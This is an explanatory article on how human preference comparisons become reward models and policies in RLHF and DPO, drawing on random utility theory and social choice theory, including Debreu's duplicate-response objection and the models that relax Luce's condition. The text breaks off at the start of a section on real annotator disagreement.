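# Random utility models and social choice in AI training from human preferences over several responses

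## How do human preferences enter AI training, and where do voting and utility theory come in?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers to the same question, and a statistical model fitted to their choices gives a score to any answer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. Developers rely on RLHF most when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, for example when the model must be suitably blunt with someone who panics the night before a presentation.

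People disagree about which answers are better, but the standard method gives each answer a single score. Turning their comparisons into scores therefore means settling the disagreement, usually without anyone having decided how. Two older theories are relevant to this step. Random utility theory, from psychology and economics, relates the choices people make among several options to how much they value each one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, deals with how to turn many people's rankings into one decision.

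### From comparisons to a trained policy

A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is one candidate output from the language model for that prompt. An annotator is a person whose choices or rankings serve as training data. Researchers call the language model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic method into three steps. Developers first take a model that only continues text and train it to answer questions. They then collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model, a learned function that assigns one number to each pair of prompt and response. Finally, they train the question-answering model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach others followed,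 used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

In the usual comparison task, an annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but Lambert notes that the developers reduced each answer to a record of which response won before they trained the reward model. When annotators rank a longer list, developers often break the ranking into pairs, according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The winning response in a comparison may still be poor, since the annotator only judged it better than the other one.

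The reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y_1 \succ y_2$ for "the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$". Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the leader 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

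Developers usually build $r$ by taking a language model and attaching a small extra layer that outputs one number, which lets it score responses that no annotator has seen. They fit it by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices. With $y_w$ for the response an annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

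A comparison contributes 0.31 to the loss if the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower, so fitting mostly corrects the comparisons that the model ranks wrongly. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so two annotators with opposite tastes affect the loss in the same way as one annotator who cannot decide.

Training the policy is a balancing act. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and it is least reliable on text unlike the text it learned from. A policy trained on the score alone can drift towards responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

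$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes them than the old one did. A larger weight $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its start. The problem has an exact solution, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give as

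$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^{*}$ into the objective. For each prompt it becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The left-hand term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and vanishes only when $\pi = \pi^{*}$.

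In this solution, a smaller $\beta$ amplifies score differences more. If one response scores 1 point higher than another, training multiplies the odds of producing it rather than the other by about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Halpern and colleagues conclude that when people disagree, an error in combining their judgements that looks minor in the scores can become very large in the policy.

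Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, and developers can train the policy on the comparisons directly:

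$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\pi(x,y_w) - r_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

DPO is simpler to run, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, and with it the single score per response.

### What human comparisons still do in 2026

RLHF made up nearly all of this kind of training when ChatGPT appeared. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes it as one component among several. Developers now put a large and growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. Preference training mostly shapes style and the parts of behaviour that are harder to specify. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both in the final stage of training its R1 reasoning model, combining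 automatically checked problems with reward models fitted to preferences.

Laboratories' own documents confirm that they still use human comparisons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card for a model released that June, describes post-training aimed at the values in "Claude's constitution", a written statement of how the model should behave, and says that Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection". Google's (2026) summary of Gemini training data lists human-preference data beside instruction data and reinforcement learning data, as does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. These passages do not give proportions, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Academic studies find that comparisons by AI judges work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons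 as a competitive advantage.

Written criteria are the main alternative to preferences. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how experts assess quality, treats rubrics (lists of criteria for grading a response) and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Models can also be trained on documents that describe principles. Anthropic found that training on AI-written documents about Claude's constitution improved the model's alignment, and that the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

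None of this removes the problem of disagreement, but it changes where it arises. When an AI judge compares responses according to written principles, its verdicts can go into the same reward-fitting formula, but somebody still has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are the exception.

### Choice as the largest of several random utilities

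The Bradley–Terry formula has a deeper justification than convenience. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that when a person compares two things, each produces an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever is stronger at that moment. In modern notation, each response $y$ has a random utility

$$U(y) = u(y) + \varepsilon(y),$$

with a fixed part $u(y)$ and a random part $\varepsilon(y)$, and the chooser takes the response with the largest total. Thurstone gave the random part a normal distribution. If each $\varepsilon(y)$ instead follows an independent Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, and the chance that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is exactly $\sigma(u(y_1) - u(y_2))$. That is the Bradley–Terry model, with the reward playing the part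 of $u$.

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same family of formulas from a condition on choices themselves, that the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on what other options are available. The economist Daniel McFadden connected these formulas to utility maximisation in the 1970s, in work on how people choose between, say, a car and a bus. The algebra is the same whether the random part stands mainly for differences between people that the researcher cannot observe, as it did for McFadden, or for fluctuation within one person, as it did for Thurstone.

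With three or more responses, each draw of the random parts of their utilities ranks all the responses. A random utility model therefore defines a probability distribution over rankings, and independent Gumbel noise is only one way to specify that distribution.

### From many rankings to one decision

Social choice theory also starts from rankings. A ranking profile lists every voter's ranking of the alternatives. Here, the voters are annotators and the alternatives are responses. When a profile is written as the share of the population that holds each ranking, it is also a probability distribution over rankings, which is why social choice theory combines so easily with random utility theory.

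A majority comparison determines which of two alternatives more voters rank higher. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that wins a majority comparison against every other alternative. The Borda score of an alternative is the share of comparisons it wins against a randomly drawn rival. Textbooks such as Stanford's *Aggregation* usually define the score in points instead. With three alternatives, a voter gives 2 points to the top one, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Dividing an alternative's total points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives the share of comparisons it wins.

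These notions can pull apart on quite ordinary data. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| 4 | A ≻ C ≻ B |
| 9 | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| 4 | C ≻ A ≻ B |
| 2 | C ≻ B ≻ A |

Three respectable voting rules pick three different winners from these ballots. C has the highest Borda score, with 25 of a possible 46 points (54%), followed by B with 52% and A with 43%. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places, eliminates C first and then elects A over B by 12 votes to 11. Majority comparisons produce no Condorcet winner because they form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. A rule called ranked pairs breaks the cycle by discarding its narrowest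 result, A's win over B, and elects B.

A better formula for combining preferences will not remove the conflict. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more alternatives, only a dictatorship, which copies one fixed person's preferences, meets three reasonable conditions. The rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two alternatives using only how people rank those two. Practical voting rules give up the last condition, and they differ in what other information they use to order two alternatives.

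Near-copies are an especially common source of trouble for language models, because responses sampled from one model are often almost the same. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group choosing a restaurant, with 52% for the Chinese one and 48% for the Indian one. Someone points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and insists on listing them separately. Its supporters hardly care which floor they sit on, but their votes split evenly, with 26% for each floor, and the Indian restaurant wins under a rule that counts only first choices.

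Now take five annotators and three responses to one prompt, where C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Three annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C. The other two rank B ≻ C ≻ A. The pairwise results are:

| Comparison | Annotators for the response named first | Annotators for the other | Share for the response named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| A against C | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| B against C | 5 | 0 | 100% |

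### Noise, or people who really differ

A 60–40 split between two responses may mean that one is a little better and that annotators make mistakes but would all agree on reflection. It may also mean that three in five people want one thing and two in five want another. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard reward fitting assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that conflicting labels are noisy observations of one truth.

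A 60/40 split between two responses does not show whether annotators choose noisily or have fixed preferences that differ. If every annotator independently picks the first response with a 60% chance each time, two annotators agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If instead 60% of a large population always pick the first response and 40% never do, two randomly drawn annotators also agree 52% of the time. Asking the same person twice would separate the cases, at least if the person has forgotten their earlier answer, because repeat answers match 52% of the time under pure noise and every time under fixed differences. Data with one label per pair contain no such repeats.

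The distinction changes what more data can achieve. If the split is noise, adding annotators averages out the errors, and a single score is a sensible summary. If people differ, more data will only measure the split more precisely, and somebody still has to decide how the model should respond to a population divided 60–40. Real data probably contain both, in proportions that vary by prompt. Disagreement about whether a proof is valid, for example, is more likely to be noise than disagreement about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

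### The case for borrowing from voting theory

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already combine people's preferences, but opaquely, and should do so deliberately. They expect this to produce fairer results that more people accept, and better answers on factual matters, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. In one of their proposals, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines the rankings before any reward model is trained on them. In another, a model is trained to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response, and the predicted ratings are combined for a sample that represents the population. Both proposals make the rule for combining preferences visible, and in the second, developers could change the rule without collecting new data. However, this is a position paper, and it reports no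 experiment showing that either proposal produces a model people like better.

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, are sympathetic to the analogy with elections but list several ways in which RLHF differs. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while the possible prompts and responses are unlimited. Voters in textbook elections rank every candidate, but each annotator sees only a tiny part of the material. Few annotators see each response, and they may not resemble the eventual users. An election ends when it has a winner, but a reward model must go on to score responses nobody has compared, to prompts nobody has annotated.

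Some classical worries about voting are less serious in this setting, though Conitzer and colleagues take dishonest feedback seriously. If two people rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third, who thinks it deserves 3, reports 0 instead, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to what the third person wanted. The median would stay at 6. Dai and Fleisig consider such tactics less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the output is a scoring function. They cite work on a simpler learning problem in which around 10% of participants had to coordinate before they could change the result much.

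Other ideas have to be redefined, which can change their meaning. To extend the Condorcet winner to unseen responses, Dai and Fleisig describe each response by a list of features and each annotator by how much they value each feature. They then require one response to score higher than another if its average advantage across annotators exceeds a set margin. This requirement can conflict with the majority's preference. If three annotators each value a response 1 more than the alternative and two each value it 2 less, the majority prefers it, but its average advantage is −0.2. With the margin set at zero, the alternative must score higher.

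Dai and Fleisig's most useful suggestion may be to split the problem into generalisation, which is predicting judgements on new text, and aggregation, which is deciding what to do when judgements conflict. They say RLHF research has focused almost exclusively on generalisation. Halpern and colleagues study aggregation separately. They fix one prompt and a set of candidate responses, assume they know exactly what share of annotators prefers each response to each of the others, and let every response take whatever score fits best. Under those conditions, too few comparisons or too small a reward model cannot explain a bad outcome.

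## What can random utility models represent that a single score cannot?

When a reward model scores three responses to a prompt, its predictions depend on only two numbers, the gaps between the scores. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and describing the share of annotators who hold each ranking takes five numbers, because the shares sum to one. A random utility model in its general form can represent any such set of shares.

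### Random utilities are distributions over rankings

Thurstone's model adds a separate random part to each response's utility. The general random utility model drops the word "separate". The utilities of the responses can depend on one another in any way, as long as exact ties have probability zero. If $S$ is the menu, meaning the set of responses on offer, the chance of choosing $y$ is

$$P(y \mid S) = \Pr\big(U(y) > U(z)\ \text{for every other } z \in S\big).$$

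Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that a random utility model is equivalent to a probability distribution over rankings, a result that *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (Colonius, 2020) builds on. Each draw of the utilities ranks the responses. To go from rankings to utilities, we can draw a ranking of the $n$ responses and give the top one a utility of $n$, the next $n-1$, and so on. In both cases, $P(y \mid S)$ is the total probability of the rankings that put $y$ above everything else on the menu $S$.

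Any other utilities in the same order would produce the same choices as the ones in that construction, so choices alone don't show how strongly anyone prefers one response to another. Estimating that strength requires an assumption about the noise.

### From Gumbel noise to Luce's independence condition

The usual assumption is independent Gumbel noise, for which $\Pr(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, gets from there to a formula for any number of options by treating all the rivals of $y$ as one. A rival $z$ has utility below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{u(z)}e^{-t})$. Since the noise terms are independent, the probabilities multiply, and

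$$\Pr\Big(\max_{z \neq y} U(z) \le t\Big) = \exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_{z \neq y} e^{u(z)}\Big).$$

This is the distribution that a single response with score $\log \sum_{z \neq y} e^{u(z)}$ would have. The contest between $y$ and its strongest rival is then an ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison, which gives

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{u(y)}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{u(z)}}.$$

This is the multinomial logit model. The Plackett–Luce model produces a full ranking by applying it repeatedly, each time to choose the best of the remaining responses.

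Dividing the formula for $a$ by the formula for $b$ leaves $e^{u(a)-u(b)}$, so the odds between two responses don't depend on what else is on the menu. This is Luce's independence condition. Luce started from the condition and derived the formula, in steps that Heckman (2023) sets out in *Probabilistic Choice Models*. If the condition holds and no response has zero probability, any response can serve as a benchmark, and each response's weight is defined as its odds against that benchmark. Choice probabilities on every menu must then be proportional to these weights, which makes the condition equivalent to multinomial logit.

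Economists call Luce's condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Social choice theorists use the same name for Arrow's condition on how a voting rule orders two alternatives, which practical voting rules don't satisfy. A reward model satisfies Luce's condition by construction but can still violate Arrow's. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), RLHF favoured the majority's choice B when the only alternative was R, but switched almost entirely to R once a third option was available.

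### Debreu's objection, with responses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the classic objection in a review of Luce's work. His example, retold in *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (Ragain and Ugander, 2016), is a choice between a recording of a Debussy quartet and two recordings of Beethoven's eighth symphony under different conductors. Adding the second Beethoven recording should mostly draw listeners from the first, but under Luce's condition it draws the same proportion of listeners from the Debussy as from the first Beethoven.

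Suppose response A advises a user to wait, B advises them to act now, and B′ is B with a few words changed. Sixty percent of annotators prefer A to either version of B, and the other 40% prefer either version to A. No annotator prefers one version of B to the other, so they pick between B and B′ at random.

| Menu | True shares | Logit fitted to the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
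| A, B′ | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| B, B′ | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| A, B, B′ | 60 / 20 / 20 | 42.9 / 28.6 / 28.6 |

To match the pairwise preferences, the logit model gives A a weight of 1.5 and the other two responses a weight of 1 each, so A's predicted share of the full menu is 1.5/3.5, or 43%. With ten versions of B, A's predicted share would fall to 13%, though 60% of people would still want A. A distribution over rankings of the three responses can keep A's share at 60% by putting 30% on each of the two rankings with A first and 20% on each of the two with A last.

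The logit model fits the pairs perfectly. A population that did follow Plackett–Luce with these weights would produce exactly the same pairwise data, so no number of two-way comparisons among A, B and B′ can reveal the mistake. Fitting the model to the three-way choices instead moves the error to the pairwise predictions. Shares of 60/20/20 imply odds of 3 to 1 for A over B, so the model predicts that A wins 75% of their direct comparisons, when the true figure is 60%.

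How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. A still has the highest score in the model fitted to pairs, so a policy that always produced the top-scoring response would produce A. But if the starting policy gives the three responses equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy produces them in exactly the logit proportions, and A appears 43% of the time. At β = 0.1, A appears 97% of the time.

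Pairwise comparisons sometimes show that a single score is inadequate. In the earlier example with five annotators, B and its paraphrase C did equally well against A, but everybody preferred B to C. To reproduce the two results against A, Bradley–Terry must give B and C equal scores, so it predicts an even split between them. Debreu also noticed that listeners may prefer one conductor's recording to another's even if both do equally well against Debussy.

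### Models that relax the condition

**Nested logit** puts similar responses into a group, or nest, and lets their noise terms be correlated. With B and B′ in one nest, the formula in Heckman's notes becomes

$$P(A \mid \{A,B,B'\}) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + \big(e^{u(B)/(1-\rho)} + e^{u(B')/(1-\rho)}\big)^{1-\rho}},$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the responses in the nest are. At $\rho = 0$ this is ordinary logit, and A gets its 42.9%. It gets 51.5% at $\rho = 0.5$ and 58.3% at $\rho = 0.9$, and approaches the correct 60% as $\rho$ approaches 1. The model can also handle a paraphrase that is slightly worse. Inside the nest, score gaps count $1/(1-\rho)$ times as much, so at $\rho = 0.95$ a gap of 0.1 means that 88% of annotators choose B over B′, while A's share against each differs by only about two points.

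Nested logit requires someone to choose the nests. Transport economists can put the buses together and leave the car on its own. Chatbot responses are harder to group, because two may give the same advice in different tones while a third matches one of them in tone and the other in length. Luce's condition also still holds within each nest. Heckman derives nested logit from utility maximisation for $\rho$ between 0 and 1, so Ragain and Ugander's claim that it lies outside the random utility class can only apply to other values of $\rho$.

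**Correlated probit** replaces the nests with a full set of correlations. The utilities follow a joint normal distribution with means $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{aa} + \Sigma_{bb} - 2\Sigma_{ab}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlations do all the work here. With independent normal noise of equal variance, fitted to the same pairs, A's share of the three-way menu comes out at 43.9%, hardly better than logit. If the utilities of B and B′ have a correlation of 0.9, it rises to about 55%.

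Correlations between utilities also make it possible to predict a person's preferences from their past choices. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) points out that under logit, someone's past choices do not change the forecast of their utility for a response they have not seen. Under correlated probit, an annotator who keeps choosing blunt answers will probably like the next one too. Heckman describes a suitable version, in which each person has their own random weights on an option's features. In this version, if two options have identical features and there is no other noise, adding the second does not change any other option's share.

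The model has no simple formula for the probability of choosing one response from many, and the integrals become harder to compute as the number of responses grows. Fitting it also requires more than pairwise comparisons. If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50/50 whatever the correlations are, so pairwise data cannot identify the correlations.

**Mixtures of logits** suppose that annotators belong to $K$ types, each with its own scores $u_k$:

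$$P(y \mid S) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k\, \frac{e^{u_k(y)}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{u_k(z)}}.$$

Here $q_k$ is the share of annotators of type $k$. Each type obeys Luce's condition, but the population as a whole need not. For example, if 60% of annotators score A 4 points above both versions of B and the other 40% score it 4 points below both, A gets 58% of the three-way choices. Ragain and Ugander cite a theorem by McFadden and Kenneth Train that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired. For a fixed list of responses, this can be done by giving every possible ranking its own type and making each type's score gaps so large that its choices almost always follow that ranking.

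That proof needs as many types as there are rankings, which is too many to use in practice. With only a few types, each type still has part of the duplicate problem. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes mixtures of Plackett–Luce models in which every copy of a response gets its own Gumbel draw. An annotator type that scores A 1 point above B would then choose A 73% of the time against one copy of B and 21% of the time against ten. If each type has fixed utilities instead, all copies of B have the same utility, and adding more doesn't affect whether the type chooses A.

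Mixtures have proved useful for describing language models' choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) combines a mixture of Bradley–Terry models with a fixed probability that the language model chooses at random. In this work, several underlying orderings predicted the language model's choices better than one.

**Mallows models** leave utilities out and describe the rankings directly. They start from a central ranking $R_0$ and make other rankings less likely the further they are from it:

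$$P(R) \propto \phi^{\,d(R_0, R)}, \qquad 0 < \phi < 1.$$

A common distance $d$ counts the pairs that two rankings order differently. With central ranking a ≻ b ≻ c and $\phi = 0.5$, the central ranking has probability 38% and its exact reverse 5%. The odds of choosing a over c are 3.2 to 1 when only those two are available and 4 to 1 when b is also available, so Luce's condition fails. But a single Mallows model describes one consensus with errors around it. For every pair of neighbours in the central ranking, the higher one must beat the lower at the same rate, so the model cannot reproduce a population with a 60–40 split over A and an even split between B and B′. Representing two opposed camps requires a mixture of Mallows models.

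The models differ a great deal in how many numbers they have to learn for one prompt:

| Model | Three responses | Ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 2 | 9 |
| Nested logit with one nest | 3 | 10 |
| Correlated probit | 4 | 53 |
| Mixture of two logits | 5 | 19 |
| Mallows | a ranking and $\phi$ | a ranking and $\phi$ |
| Any distribution over rankings | 5 | 3,628,799 |

### Duplicates in reward training

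*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) was early to apply Debreu's objection to language models, using duplicates of the response that the majority prefers. If a menu has two responses of a kind that 60% of annotators like and one of a kind that the other 40% like, the majority splits its choices between its two responses, and the shares are 30/30/40. A logit model fitted to these choices scores the minority's response about 0.29 higher than each of the other two. If the same annotators were shown one response of each kind, their choices would produce the right order, with the majority's response first.

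They also proved a general result for two groups of annotators, each indifferent among responses of the kind it prefers. Reward training on menus of three or more favours the minority if the majority's kind makes up a larger share of the responses in mixed menus (those containing both kinds) than the majority makes up of the annotators. In their simulation, 60% of annotators were in the majority and the starting model produced the majority's kind 80% of the time. The majority's kind then makes up 66% of the responses in mixed menus of four, so training favours the minority. A starting model that serves the majority well therefore makes this reversal more likely. With pairs, every mixed menu has one response of each kind, so training favours the majority.

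DPO fails under the same condition. In both proofs, the KL penalty becomes negligible as the data grow, so the policy almost always produces the kind of response the minority prefers. With a fixed penalty, the size of the shift toward those responses depends on β. A score gap of 0.29 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by 1.3 at β = 1 and by about 18 at β = 0.1.

The paper also tests real reward models, on the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. The researchers simulated annotators with GPT-4, asking it for the best concise answer 30% of the time and the best informative answer 70% of the time. They trained one reward model on 800 pairs, each with one response from each system, and another on 800 menus, each with one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4. In both cases, the simulated annotators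 chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time. On new pairs, the model trained on pairs picked the preferred response about 70% of the time, but the model trained on menus of four did so less than half the time. As before, this happened because 70% divided among three GPT-4 responses is about 23% each, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 response.

This demonstration of the mechanism uses one prompt, artificial annotators and a menu built to trigger the fault, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training data would trigger it. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is not pronounced in the usual approach of fitting a reward model to pairs. They suggest that splitting a larger choice into pairs might help, but that depends on what annotators report. If annotators name only their favourite from the 30/30/40 menu, and developers record it as beating the other two, each majority response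 still loses to the minority one by 40 wins to 30. If annotators rank all three, each majority response beats the minority one 60–40. InstructGPT's developers split full rankings into pairs, which avoids this error.

Using only pairwise comparisons does not protect some other training methods. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the spread of opinion, uses the policy's own log-probabilities as the scores. Suppose there are 10 responses of the majority's kind and $n$ of the minority's, and people choose the majority's kind in 60% of pairwise comparisons between the two. Ignoring the penalty, the policy produces the majority's kind with probability $15/(15+n)$. This is the intended 60% when $n = 10$ but only 13% when $n = 100$. Xu and colleagues expect this effect to create a bias towards long answers, because there are more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one.

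They left the design of better algorithms to others. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues have since studied how to learn correlated probit from three-way choices. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, built a training framework that accepts many choice models and tried it with multinomial logit and a Mallows model. The framework can change how rewards turn into choices, but it still gives each response a single reward, the same for every annotator, and choice probabilities can depend on the menu only through those rewards.

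### What no random utility model can represent

Adding a response to a menu $S$ can never raise $P(a \mid S)$, the chance that a response $a$ already on the menu is chosen. This property is called regularity. It holds because anyone who ranks $a$ above everything else on the larger menu also ranks it above everything else on the smaller one.

People sometimes violate regularity. In the best-known case, the decoy effect, an option becomes more popular when a clearly inferior version of it is added. Suppose annotators split evenly between a thorough answer and a short one, but 60% choose the thorough answer once a third response offers the same detail with mistakes in it. No distribution over rankings can produce that increase, however many types or correlations the model has, because annotators' preferences would have to change with which responses are shown.

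With three responses, choice probabilities only have to satisfy regularity, but with four or more they must meet further conditions. Suppose $a$ gets 50% against $b$ alone, 40% when $c$ is added, 40% when $d$ is added instead, and 20% when both are added. This is consistent with regularity, since each addition lowers $a$'s share. But $a$ loses 10 points to $c$ alone, 10 to $d$ alone, and 30 to both together. Anyone who leaves $a$ when both are added ranks $c$ or $d$ above $a$, and would also have left when that response was added alone, so the joint loss can't exceed 20 points. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) gives the general form of these conditions, which uses the Block–Marschak polynomials. Each polynomial equals the share of people who rank a response first on some menu and below everything outside it, so none can be negative. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978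 that if none is negative, some random utility model produces the choice probabilities.

Those tests require choices from menus of every size. A simpler one needs only pairs. For any three responses,

$$1 \le P(a \succ b) + P(b \succ c) + P(c \succ a) \le 2.$$

To prove it, count how many of the three statements are true in each possible ranking:

| Ranking | a ≻ b | b ≻ c | c ≻ a | Number true |
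|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| a ≻ c ≻ b | yes | no | no | 1 |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | no | yes | no | 1 |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | no | no | yes | 1 |

Every ranking of responses A, B and C makes one or two of these statements true: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a random utility model, the probabilities of the three statements add up to the average of that count over the population, so their sum lies between 1 and 2. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* reports that meeting these bounds for every three options is also sufficient for pairwise data on up to five options. With six or more, there are additional constraints, and *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that anyone will find a manageable list of them that works for every number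 of options. Failing the test on any three responses therefore rules out every random utility model, but with six or more responses, passing it does not show that such a model fits the data.

The inequality allows majority cycles, such as the earlier one among 23 voters, where the three shares add up to 1.74. But it limits their strength, because at least one win in a three-way cycle must have a share of 66.7% or less. Models with simpler noise allow only weaker cycles or none. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) show in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that if the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, the response with the higher fixed utility wins more than half the time, so cycles cannot occur. If the terms are independent but have different distributions, like dice with different numbers on their faces, the weakest win in a three-way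 cycle can reach 61.8%.

Some models can represent choices that no random utility model can. In Ragain and Ugander's pairwise choice Markov chain, an imaginary marker jumps between the responses on the menu, with a separate jump rate for each ordered pair. The probability of choosing a response is the long-run share of time the marker spends on it. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, each 80% of the time. These three probabilities add up to 2.4, but a random utility model allows at most 2. With only $a$ and $c$ on the menu, $a$ is chosen 20% of the time. Adding $b$ raises that to a third, by symmetry, which a random utility model also rules out. The Markov chain model includes multinomial logit as a special case, and it predicted commuting and shopping trips in San Francisco significantly better than logit did. However, it needs 90 jump rates for ten responses, and a way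 to estimate them for responses nobody has compared.

Makhijani and Ugander propose a model in which each option has three attributes and wins if it comes out ahead on at least two of them, after noise. It can represent cycles of any strength. They also prove that no pairwise model that allows cycles has a concave log-likelihood, so fitting can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. This matters less for a reward model built on a neural network, which has no guarantee of reaching the best solution anyway. The benefit may also be small, because strong cycles seem to be rare. In a dataset of ratings for 100 jokes, they found cycles in 90 of the 161,700 triples. Among 35 characters in the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*, where some fighters are designed to counter others, they found cycles in 476 of 6,545 triples, or about 7%.

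## Do real judgements of AI responses depart from the standard model?

Annotators who compare the same two responses often choose different ones. A model that gives each response a single score can account for disagreement that comes from random error or from the two responses being about equally good. It can't represent lasting differences in taste, or choices that depend on which other responses annotators see. Several studies measure how much annotators disagree, but few distinguish between these four causes.

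### How often annotators disagree, and about what

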